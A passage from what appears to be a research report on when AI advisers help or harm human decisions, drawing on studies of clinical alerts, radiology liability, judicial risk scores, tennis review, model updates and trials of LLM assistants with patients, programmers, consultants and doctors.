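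The harm occurs only if the patients predicted to do badly had been receiving the treatment and benefiting from it. Doctors must also respond to the prediction by withholding the treatment, and patients must lose more from this than they gain by avoiding side effects. If the hospital had instead withheld the treatment from patients with slow-growing tumours and their survival had fallen from 70% to 50%, the AUC would have dropped to 0.55, and ordinary monitoring might have caught the problem. The proof shows that this harm is possible, but not how often it happens. The conditions for it are most likely to hold where a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient.

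Retraining the model can remove the one warning sign, its poor calibration. If the hospital retrains it on the new records, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and will be well calibrated again. Those records will contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital can't learn from them that the treatment used to double those patients' chance of surviving the year.

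## How rules, liability and model updates change decisions

A hospital or court that adopts an AI adviser also sets rules for its use, including how easily staff can reject its advice. Other rules, such as malpractice law, apply even if they weren't written with the adviser in mind. Both kinds of rules can change people's decisions even when the advice stays the same, and some of the resulting harm comes from the rules alone.

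### An alert that doctors could hardly refuse

Doctors override most drug alerts, so a hospital might want to make the important ones hard to override. Brian Strom and colleagues tested such an alert at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, and Strom told Penn Medicine that few other drug interactions have been shown to matter.

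Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a "nearly hard stop" or to the hospitals' existing system, which relied on pharmacists. The nearly hard stop blocked an order for the second of two drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, the trial's measure of a successful alert, after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (14%) with the existing system.

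After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because the new alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, though none were harmed. According to Penn Medicine, the same board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that a comparison group would be unethical.

If clinicians had responded to the 194 alerts as the comparison group did, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The nearly hard stop therefore changed about 85 more orders, with one known delay for every 21 of them. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those patients would have bled, which a count of orders doesn't measure. A dropped order also counts as a success whether the patient avoided a dangerous combination or missed a necessary drug.

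The warning was correct, but enforcing it made sense only if leaving out one drug was safer than giving both. Suppose 100 patients are prescribed both drugs, and the combination gives each a 3% chance of a serious bleed. Ten of them also have a 30% chance of serious harm if either drug is delayed. On average, blocking all 100 orders would prevent three bleeds but cause three other serious harms. Blocking orders only for the 90 patients who can safely wait would prevent 2.7 bleeds and cause no other harm.

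The delays therefore came from the rule, not the advice. Letting doctors quickly give a medical reason for the order would probably have prevented them. After the trial, the hospitals had a pharmacist call whenever a doctor ordered both drugs. A doctor can explain an exception over the phone, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. But this appears to be the same system that changed only 14% of orders in the trial, so the hospitals may also have given up much of the rule's benefit.

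Harm of this kind seems to be unusual among drug alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Another exception was an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after the alert was introduced.

### Blame for disagreeing with an AI

Doctors who are free to overrule an AI may still worry about being sued if the AI turns out to be right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments with mock jurors that suggest this worry is reasonable.

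Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public judged invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed, with the exact figure for the last row from Bettelheim:

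| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a stated share of its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

When the AI had found the lung cancer that the radiologist missed, 79% of participants sided with the patient. Participants who knew how often the AI was wrong were less likely to blame a radiologist who disagreed with it.

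The participants' reaction is partly reasonable, because if an AI found the bleed, it was probably visible, and the flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But lawsuits over missed diagnoses give a misleading picture of how often radiologists are wrong to overrule an AI. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed, and radiologists dismiss 850 of the false flags and five of the true ones. They are right in 99.4% of these dismissals, but only the five mistakes can lead to a lawsuit for a missed bleed.

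Fear of such lawsuits could lead radiologists to order more tests. Suppose a radiologist orders a follow-up scan whenever the chance of disease is above 5%, a threshold that balances the downsides of a scan against the harm of a miss. If the harm of a miss to the radiologist is proportional to the share of jurors who would assign blame, the threshold falls to 3.8% when the AI flags something. When the AI finds nothing, the threshold rises to 5.6%, so the radiologist orders slightly fewer scans. This second effect is less certain, because each version of the case had at most about 260 participants and chance could explain the difference between 56% and 50%. A radiologist who responds this way is not showing automation bias, because they defer to the AI to avoid blame and not because they misjudge its accuracy.

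Bernstein expects more of this "defensive medicine", but the experiments measured mock jurors' opinions, not radiologists' behavior. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and there are few legal precedents so far.

In a 2026 follow-up, the team used the same brain-bleed case (Penn State Health News, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026). When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, 75% of participants blamed the radiologist. When the radiologist looked twice, 53% did (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). A second look could therefore protect radiologists, but it would use up some of the time hospitals hope to save with AI. Nobody knows whether a second look would also reduce blame when the AI misses something (AJMC, 2026).

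The same AI flag would put less pressure on doctors under different liability rules, so here too the problem is not the AI's advice. The most direct remedy the experiments support is to tell jurors how often the AI is wrong. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. Depending on their wording, such laws might not help a doctor who overruled an AI that was right.

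### Judges who follow the score for some defendants

Following advice can also protect people from blame. A judge who releases a defendant before trial may be blamed if that person commits a crime, but nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have behaved well. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that this can push judges towards harsher decisions.

Kentucky judges could already see whether a formula rated each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law left the formula unchanged but recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without *money bail*, a sum defendants must post to leave jail.

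*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, as a comparison group. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The law also made judges consider the risk ratings, so some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, the 2025 version attributes a relative increase of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself, for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Albright attributes this effect to judges being able to share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature if they had followed the recommendation.

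The recommendation helped white defendants more. Their rate of release without money bail rose by 17.5 points, compared with 9.4 points for Black defendants, although the two groups' rates had been similar beforehand. Most of the difference arose because judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Such a gap can appear even if every judge treats both groups the same. Suppose two judges each release 30% of defendants without money bail before the recommendation:

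| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released after the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 900 | 50 | 50% |
| Judge B | 100 | 150 | 35% |

Overall, 48.5% of white defendants and about 39% of Black defendants now avoid money bail. Both rates have risen, but the gap between them is new.

Albright could not establish why the judges differed. The link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright adjusted for whether a county was rural. The 2025 version leaves the racial analysis out of its main sections. According to Albright, if every judge had followed the recommendation, the gap between all Black and all white defendants would have been 3.3 points instead of 9.3.

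In Virginia, however, more young people would have gone to prison if judges had fully followed the risk scores. Courts there began using the scores in the early 2000s to sentence people for nonviolent felonies. Low-risk defendants were recommended for alternatives to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just above and below the low-risk cut-off. Those who barely qualified as low risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But higher-risk defendants received longer sentences, so the overall incarceration rate did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

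Judges often went easier on young defendants than the scores recommended. The table shows how sentences changed for defendants under 23 compared with older ones:

| | What happened | If judges had always followed the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Sentence length | 12% longer | 53% longer |

Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. Disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the scores, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high score.

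Whether an override is a mistake depends on what the court is trying to do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The comparison was based on how well overrides predicted misconduct, so leniency towards a high-risk young defendant would count as an error. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, but being young raises a defendant's Virginia risk score. It is much harder to justify showing that leniency more often to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score.

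The uneven results in both states came mainly from how judges used their discretion. In Virginia, the scores were partly responsible because they rated young and Black defendants as higher risk on average. The scores may also have added little to what judges already knew, since even Stevenson and Doleac's best model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. In the published version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Instead of requiring strict adherence, lawmakers could have decided in advance how youth should count in sentencing, and courts could have tracked overrides by judge and by group to catch uneven treatment early.

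### Umpires who know that a machine may correct them

People may also change their decisions because an accurate system will check them afterwards. In 2006, professional tennis introduced such a system, Hawk-Eye, which uses cameras and has an average error of 3.6 mm. Umpires called a ball in or out without its help, but players could challenge a few calls per set. Hawk-Eye then showed everyone in the stadium where the ball had landed.

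In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied 109 tennis matches played before players could challenge calls and 589 played after. Hawk-Eye recorded where the balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could count the mistakes in umpires' original calls. Before challenges were allowed, umpires wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. That rate rose by 8.6 percentage points after challenges were introduced, while the rate of wrong "out" calls on balls up to 20 mm inside the line fell by 4.1 points.

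The likely reason is that overturning an "out" call causes more trouble than overturning an "in" call. A challenge that overturns an "in" call during a rally settles the point, but an "out" call has already stopped play, so if it is overturned, the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start another argument. Umpires could reduce this risk by calling doubtful balls in. After a public reversal of an "out" call, they also became more likely to call close balls in for the rest of the match.

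Players did not lose out overall. These are the errors per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line:

| | Before review | With review, original calls | With review, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out balls called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| In balls called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |

Umpires made more wrong "in" calls under review, but challenges corrected 34% of them, so fewer remained than before review. If challenges had corrected less than about 9%, the number remaining would have risen. An organisation could therefore introduce an accurate check and end up with more of the errors that matter most to it. In other settings, the two kinds of error can differ enormously in the harm they do, as when a court convicts an innocent person or acquits a guilty one.

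The tournaments did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed under both systems, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. If the shift is real, the review procedure caused it, not Hawk-Eye's accuracy. Tennis could have reduced the incentive by making reversed "in" calls and reversed "out" calls equally easy to settle. Checking every close call automatically would have corrected more of the resulting errors, but it could not have restored rallies that a wrong "out" call had already stopped.

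### A better version with errors in new places

People who work with an adviser may learn over time which of its answers to trust, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital, and who has learned that its predictions for elderly patients are reliable. The developer then replaces this AI, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the predictions for those patients.

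Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in an online game. Paid participants decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Participants saw the result after each decision, so they could learn that the AI failed on, say, blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Participants scored higher than they would have without the update if the new version made no new errors, but lower if it made errors on objects that the old one had got right.

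The game's payments show why. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and the old AI is wrong about all of them and right about everything else. A participant who has learned this accepts its advice on the other 80 objects and earns 80 × $0.04 = $3.20. Now suppose that one new version is wrong about only 15 of the blue squares, while another is right about all the blue squares but wrong about 15 red circles. Both are 85% accurate:

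| Version | AI is right | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| New, wrong about 15 blue squares | 85% | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| New, wrong about 15 red circles | 85% | $0.20 | $3.40 |

With the last version, a participant with old habits earns $2.60 from 65 right answers and loses $2.40 on the red circles. A participant who relearned would earn only 20 cents more than before the update. Each object judged with old habits costs 3 cents on average, and each judged with new habits gains 0.2 cents, so it takes 15 objects judged with new habits to make up for one judged with old habits.

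The game was designed so that participants could learn where the AI was unreliable, and the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one. Participants also saw their mistakes immediately. Doctors who rarely learn how their patients fared might keep an outdated habit for much longer. But they might also never have learned where the old version was reliable, in which case an update would disrupt less.

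*Compatibility* is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, it is 100% for the version that is wrong about blue squares and 65/80, or 81%, for the other. Bansal and colleagues found that real prediction models can have much lower compatibility. They trained models on 200 records and then on 5,000. For one type of model predicting hospital deaths, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%. Most real updates involve a much smaller change in the data, so they may cause less disruption.

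In this case the advice itself is part of the cause, because its errors have moved. But the new version would do no harm to someone who had never used the old one, so the decision to replace it without preparing its users matters too. Bansal and colleagues propose a different way to train the new version. Training normally minimises a *loss*, a number that grows as predictions get worse. They add a penalty:

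total loss = loss on all cases + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. Up to a point, this made models considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a substantial loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, and the results varied widely between them. Developers who can't avoid new errors could at least tell users where to expect them. In the readmission example, the doctor would need to know that predictions for elderly patients had become less reliable, not just that overall accuracy had risen to 98%.

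## Which of these effects appear with general-purpose AI assistants

Most of the advisers described so far produce one kind of output for each case, such as a probability or a mark on an X-ray. Users of a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude decide when to ask and what to type, and they get back prose or a finished piece of work.

A general-purpose assistant avoids some of the earlier problems. It waits for questions, so it doesn't flood anyone with alerts, and a doctor can ask it what to do for a patient as well as how ill the patient is. But it may have only the facts that its user thought to type, whereas the AI in the radiology experiment received the whole X-ray whatever the radiologist did. A wrong answer can also read as fluently as a right one, and checking it takes time. A radiologist can dismiss a probability in a second, but a programmer may have to read 200 lines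 of code to find out whether they work. The argument that information can't hurt depends on people being able to ignore advice without losing anything, but someone who has asked for a piece of work, waited for it and read it has already spent time on it.

### Members of the public asking about symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 UK adults in 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions that led them to choose it.

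Chance determined whether a participant consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario without a human user:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
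|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants with a model did far worse than this, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of answers in all three groups. The comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which works out to a little under half of answers. On this measure, the models impaired their users relative to people with a search engine, rather than people with no help. Choosing the right action matters more for safety, and the models made no detectable difference to that choice. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time.

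Some relevant conditions never came up in the conversation, often because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. Other relevant conditions came up, but participants did not include them in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

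The models made mistakes too. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Real patients might do better or worse than these participants, who earned a flat £2.25 and had to pick out the symptoms from a written description, so some omissions may reflect careless reading. A frightened person might describe their own symptoms more fully, or less clearly. The models' scores without users are also a high standard for comparison, because few patients would type an account as complete as one that three doctors wrote.

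### Programmers who were slower but felt faster

An assistant can slow its user down even if the finished work is good. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied 16 programmers working on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

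Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% reduction. Outside experts predicted larger reductions, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers. Code quality looked similar with and without AI, so better work doesn't seem to have made up for the delay.

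In screen recordings, programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They instead spent that time prompting the AI, waiting for its output (4% of their time), and reviewing and correcting that output (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

A simple calculation shows how this can slow an expert down. Suppose that asking for a piece of code and checking it takes 15 minutes, and that the programmer writes the code by hand if the AI's version is no good. If writing it by hand takes *h* minutes and the AI succeeds a share *p* of the time, the job takes 15 + (1 − *p*) × *h* minutes on average. The AI saves time only if *p* is greater than 15/*h*:

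| Time to write it by hand | Average with an AI that succeeds 44% of the time | Average with an AI that succeeds 80% of the time | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 75% |
| 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 21 minutes | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 25% |

The same AI slows down someone who knows the project well and speeds up a newcomer. This fits Becker and colleagues' finding that AI slowed programmers more on tasks they knew better, although the researchers caution that they had too little data to be confident about any single explanation.

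The programmers could choose not to use AI, and would presumably have used it less if they had known it was slowing them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. A tool that makes work slower but less tiring could still be worth using, but this trial did not show whether they were making that trade.

### Later measurements with better tools

Coding tools have changed greatly since then, and METR's later results suggest a speedup instead of a slowdown. In February, METR (2026) described a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

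METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit of AI, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided listing jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

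A reanalysis of the data supports this concern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a time saving of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. If programmers mainly kept such tasks out of the experiment, it missed some of the largest gains.

People's own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference would make sense if people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before. Even the lower figures deserve some doubt, because programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

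Giving every participant an AI is one way around the shortage of volunteers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, gave participants eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those randomly assigned to Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is good evidence that a better assistant improves a team's performance on such a task. But no group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether either assistant made people perform worse than they would have alone.

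Writing code faster doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents, which carry out longer tasks semi-independently, increased the lines of code written by 30% and the number of changes submitted for review by 23%. But the firms did not complete significantly more work, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the code, asked for revisions more often and wrote more comments, so some of the work of checking had moved from the person using the AI to the reviewer. Firms weren't randomly assigned to adopt the tools, so other differences between them could have influenced these figures.

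### Consultants and a task chosen to defeat the AI

People can also do worse with an assistant because they believe its wrong answers. The best-known example is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment on 758 management consultants by Dell'Acqua (who also ran the recruiter experiment) and colleagues. The "frontier" separates tasks that AI does well from those it does badly, and it is "jagged" because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

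In a study described in Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), consultants worked alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more product-development tasks than those working alone, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, 84.5% of consultants working alone reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

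This result shows impairment relative to a group working without AI, which the trial of physicians in Pakistan could not show. But the researchers chose the business case because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result measures the harm from following bad advice, not how often consultants would meet such a case.

The experiment dates from 2023, although a journal published it only in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). Current models might well solve that business case, but they still fail at other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which are among the strongest available.

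### Doctors with language models

In early studies, language models helped doctors little or not at all, but did not make their performance worse. Bean and colleagues cite two such studies. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the other study, physicians with a language model did only marginally better than those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

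A trial called ALLIANCE, which appeared as a preprint at the end of August 2026, tested a product built for doctors. Prof. Valmed is a language model that can legally be sold for medical use in the European Union. As MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use Prof. Valmed. The others could use any resource except a language model, according to the registry entry republished by Syfrah. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) adds the scores from before physicians consulted anything:

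| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis right beforehand | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis right afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among the top three afterwards | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The difference in time is statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy afterwards are not. Accuracy rose 11 points with the AI, but physicians with ordinary references improved just as much. Without that comparison group, the rise would have looked like a benefit of the AI.

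Physicians with Prof. Valmed made about as many mistakes as the comparison group in less than half the time, so Yesil Science's warning that the software accelerates "confident mistakes" is too harsh. They were overconfident, with an average confidence of 57% in diagnoses that were right 33% of the time. But the comparison group was overconfident too, and the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly. The researchers also report signs that physicians relied on the AI too much.

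Physicians had little accuracy to gain from Prof. Valmed, which on its own was right 33.3% of the time, slightly less often than physicians with other resources. The trial also used only three cases, so one easy or difficult diagnosis could change all these percentages considerably. It is better evidence for time savings on cases like these than for any general conclusion about accuracy.

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had nearly the opposite result. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. But they took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the students with conventional resources. Students have more to learn from an assistant than qualified doctors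 do, and the extra time may also have helped. The two trials also used different cases and software, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Neither these trials nor the earlier experiments with doctors followed real patients.

### Checking debt cases and answering quiz questions

Two 2026 studies in which human-AI teams did well suggest what makes an assistant useful. One concerns default judgments, which courts grant when the person being sued doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and its staff spend about four minutes on each. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the amount should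 have been lower.

The researchers built an assistant that uses language models to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the documents prove who owns the debt. It finds relevant passages in the case files, verifies them, and then writes a recommendation that links to them. In a randomised experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The largest gains were on requirements that involved a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62%.

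This design avoids much of what went wrong for patients and programmers. The assistant has the whole file, so its answers don't depend on what the user remembers to type. The questions are the same in every case, and a reviewer can check an answer by reading a highlighted passage, which is much quicker than searching about 55 pages. These features also make the assistant more like a specialised tool than a general-purpose one. Worledge and colleagues tested law students, who had more time than court staff do. Hurried staff might benefit more from help with searching, or they might stop opening the highlighted passages.

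The other study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), covers 24 matches at quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer. The teams did better than either the players or the AIs alone.

Players rarely went wrong by trusting the AIs too much. In 1.7% of cases they dropped a correct answer for an AI's wrong one, and in 3.9% they failed to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In disagreements, the confidence scores predicted who was right little better than chance. Players' errors fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, which fits the evidence that feedback helps people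 learn when to rely on an adviser.

When one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other was right, the players rejected the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Siding with the majority may be partly sensible, because it can be the best policy overall, and this figure counts only cases in which the majority was wrong. But if the two AIs made similar errors, players who treated their answers as independent opinions would be double counting.

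Some of the teams' advantage probably comes from the design. The organisers wrote questions on which people's and AI's strengths would complement each other, and the players had a second chance to think. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a correct answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first.

### When the AI is much better than its user

In ChatBench, the stronger AI helped people even though they underused its advice. The only loss was that people using the AI did worse than the AI alone. But the questions already contained all the information the AI needed.

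When the AI depends on its user for information, greater ability may help much less. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its answers when given the full scenario. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, and in at most 34.5% of participants' final answers. If a model with perfect medical knowledge lost the same proportion at each step, only about 36% of final answers would include a relevant condition. If the model instead drew out the missing symptoms, so that a relevant condition came up in 94.7% of conversations, the figure would be about 50%, roughly the level of the comparison group. These rough estimates ignore participants who named a condition that never came up in conversation. To do much better than a search engine, the model would also have to make clear which of its suggestions mattered.

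Programming is more favourable, because an assistant can read the code and often test the result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly improving in the abilities that matter for AI research. When a test can settle whether the work is right, users can benefit from the AI's help without being as good as the AI. Without such a test, a less able user can't reliably find the remaining errors, and reading the work more slowly may not help.

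The table applies this to each mechanism in the report, along with the two that are specific to assistants:

| Mechanism | Status for assistants | Evidence or reason | If the AI is much better than its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-counted evidence | Plausible but untested | Estimates of overlap in ChatBench are too uncertain | In the model, it can't make the team worse than the person alone |
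| Reduced effort | Plausible; harm untested | Physicians in ALLIANCE spent less time with no detectable loss of accuracy | Less harmful on average, but people catch fewer rare errors |
| Fading skill | Shown in short experiments | Programmers learned less about a new software library | Matters mainly when people must check the AI or work without it |
| Following wrong advice | Shown | Consultants did worse than those without GPT-4 | Less frequent, but errors are harder to spot |
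| Alert fatigue | Weakened by design | The user starts the conversation; agents that often ask for approval could bring it back | Fewer false alarms, but possibly more work to review |
| Overdiagnosis | Plausible but untested | Members of the public did not rate their symptoms as significantly more urgent | May increase if the AI finds more harmless conditions |
| Risk scores that do not say what helps | Weakened by design | Users can ask what to do, though the answer may not improve outcomes | Depends on whether it knows which actions work |
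| Rules and liability | Plausible but untested | The experiments with mock jurors concerned AI that reads scans | More pressure to defer |
| Updates that move errors | Plausible but untested | Developers replace models often, and users may keep old habits | New errors are rarer, but users may have stopped checking |
| Information lost in conversation | Shown | Patients left out symptoms and overlooked correct suggestions | Persists unless the AI draws out what is missing |
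| Time spent asking and checking | Shown with early-2025 tools | Later results suggest a saving for programmers, but reviewers have more to do | Small where a test can check the work, large where only an expert can |

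## How to detect the harm before full deployment

An organisation can find many of these problems before everyone starts using an AI adviser, but no single test reveals all of them. The cheapest tests show how much work the adviser will create and where it makes mistakes. The organisation needs an experiment to find out how people respond to the advice and a trial to find out whether anyone is better off. People lose skill so slowly that testing has to continue after launch.

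### Running the adviser without showing its output

In *silent mode*, an AI adviser runs on real cases as they arrive, but nobody sees its output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends silent mode for checking accuracy on local patients, comparing groups of patients and estimating how many alerts to expect.

Local accuracy can be far below what the developers measured. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 at first but 0.50 in silent mode, no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the hospital's image format had all changed. After the developers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent runs.

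Silent mode can also show how the alerts would affect staff. Suppose an adviser raises 672 silent alerts on one ward in four weeks. With three shifts a day, that is eight alerts per shift, or two for each of four nurses. Reviewers then examine 200 of the alerts and find that 40 are true, a positive predictive value of 20%. But records show that in 30 of those 40 cases, staff had already ordered the right tests before the alert. Only 10 of the 200 alerts, or 5%, would have given staff new information, which is about one every two and a half shifts. A hospital that looked only at the 20% would overrate the adviser. Reviewers can also check whether staff could have done anything useful in response to those 10 alerts, since the kidney alerts were correct and still brought no overall benefit.

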